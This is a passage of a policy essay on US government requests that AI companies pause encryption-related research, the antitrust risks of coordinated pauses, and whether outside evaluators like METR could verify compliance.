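The government's dealings with companies can also slow development. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 6 December 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause this line of work. It is unclear whether all of them did.

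Despite the headline, that request concerned one kind of research, not AI development in general. VandeHei separately reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back" several. The article doesn't name those models or explain whether their developers could have refused. Its main claims have no named source, though companies and officials have publicly confirmed part of the background. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic said their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, and that these posed no immediate threat.

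Officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work and use it to break encryption. This made a rival's threat a reason for American companies to stop, though such threats are usually cited as a reason to go faster. The case for pausing is strongest if Chinese laboratories could get the results only by stealing them. If they could soon find the same weaknesses themselves, a pause would mostly delay American defenders. Two American companies found weaknesses independently, which suggests that others could too and makes a quick public warning more important than a long pause. The NSA issued such a warning sooner than the companies had expected.

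Whether a pause makes sense therefore depends partly on an estimate of how good Chinese AI is at this kind of mathematics. A company that receives such a request could reasonably ask to see the estimate. Section 701 would be a poor way to provide it, because the company would want to use the estimate to decide what research to do, and the section allows only defensive uses against malicious activity.

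The NSA also has its own interests. It protects American communications and breaks foreign codes, so it may value a weakness that nobody else knows about. VandeHei doesn't suggest that this motivated the request, and the public warning is evidence against it. But a company that gets both intelligence and requests from the same agency has few ways to check whether the agency shaped the intelligence to support the requests.

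Little is public about how President Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, deals with companies. Its leader, Jay Clayton, is also director of national intelligence, and his responsibilities in that job include the NSA. VandeHei, who calls the group the "Super Intelligence Task Force", infers that the NSA's hidden role in AI safety almost certainly influenced the choice of Clayton. The article attributes the request to pause to the administration, not to the task force. In December Clayton said publicly that cooperation between the companies and the government was "essential" to America's commercial leadership and national security. If the task force has both aims, they may conflict when a company asks permission to release a profitable model.

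### Competitors and antitrust law

A company that pauses will want to know whether its competitors have paused too. If it asks them directly, it risks breaking antitrust law, which forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Exchanging information isn't always illegal, but plans for future products are among the riskiest things to exchange.

Sharing information about threats carries less antitrust risk. American regulators said in 2014 that properly designed exchanges about cyber threats were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempted many such exchanges from antitrust law, although Congress let it lapse in 2025 and then revived it only for short periods. The act doesn't clearly cover distillation, because it doesn't count conduct as a threat if it only breaks consumer terms of service, and the September advisory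 is partly about broken terms of use. Companies could reply that fraud and theft are much more than a breach of terms. Section 701 would allow group briefings but doesn't exempt the participants from antitrust law.

The 2015 law also doesn't protect exchanges about "future competitive planning". OpenAI could probably warn Anthropic about a suspicious account, but it would take a much bigger risk by telling Anthropic that its next model was two months ahead and would come out in March.

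The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that chatbot subscribers were suing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, arguing that their leaders' public support for slower AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. This may be hard to prove, because courts normally want evidence of an actual agreement and executives can reach the same opinion separately. But even a weak lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing the pace of AI development.

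Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow talks on safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published answers from antitrust experts. Most of them opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

A government request doesn't fully remove the antitrust risk. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected oil companies' defence that officials had known about their price-fixing scheme and tacitly approved it. If officials privately ask three AI companies to pause and tell each one that the others have agreed, a customer might later claim that the three had an agreement with each other. The companies would have a good defence if each could show that it acted for security reasons and would have paused anyway.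 They would be safer still if Congress had authorised the request.

### Evaluators with access to several companies

Outside evaluators could give companies some of this reassurance without letting them see each other's plans. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI, access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced that METR would also be one of its four embedded assessors, along with Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can remove confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication.

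METR may therefore learn things about each company that the other doesn't know. If both agreed, at the government's request, to pause one line of research, METR could check each company's records and report only that both had kept their word, without revealing how far either had got. This could make a pause easier to keep, because a company that suspects its competitor of continuing in secret has a reason to do the same.

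Such an arrangement would need terms beyond those METR has published. The agreed scope of METR's access to OpenAI may not include every research project, and METR can't vouch for work it isn't allowed to see. METR would also have to avoid passing on more than the companies had agreed to share. If it told Anthropic that OpenAI had a stronger unreleased model, it could speed up Anthropic's work, betray OpenAI's confidence and become a channel for the kind of exchange that antitrust law discourages. Anthropic's staff might even infer from a sudden change in METR's questions that it had seen something important elsewhere.

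With the companies' consent, an evaluator could also estimate for the government how far the companies' internal models are ahead of their public ones. That would reduce the uncertainty in the American half of the full gap. METR has no comparable access to DeepSeek or Moonshot, so estimates of the Chinese half would still depend on released models and secret intelligence.
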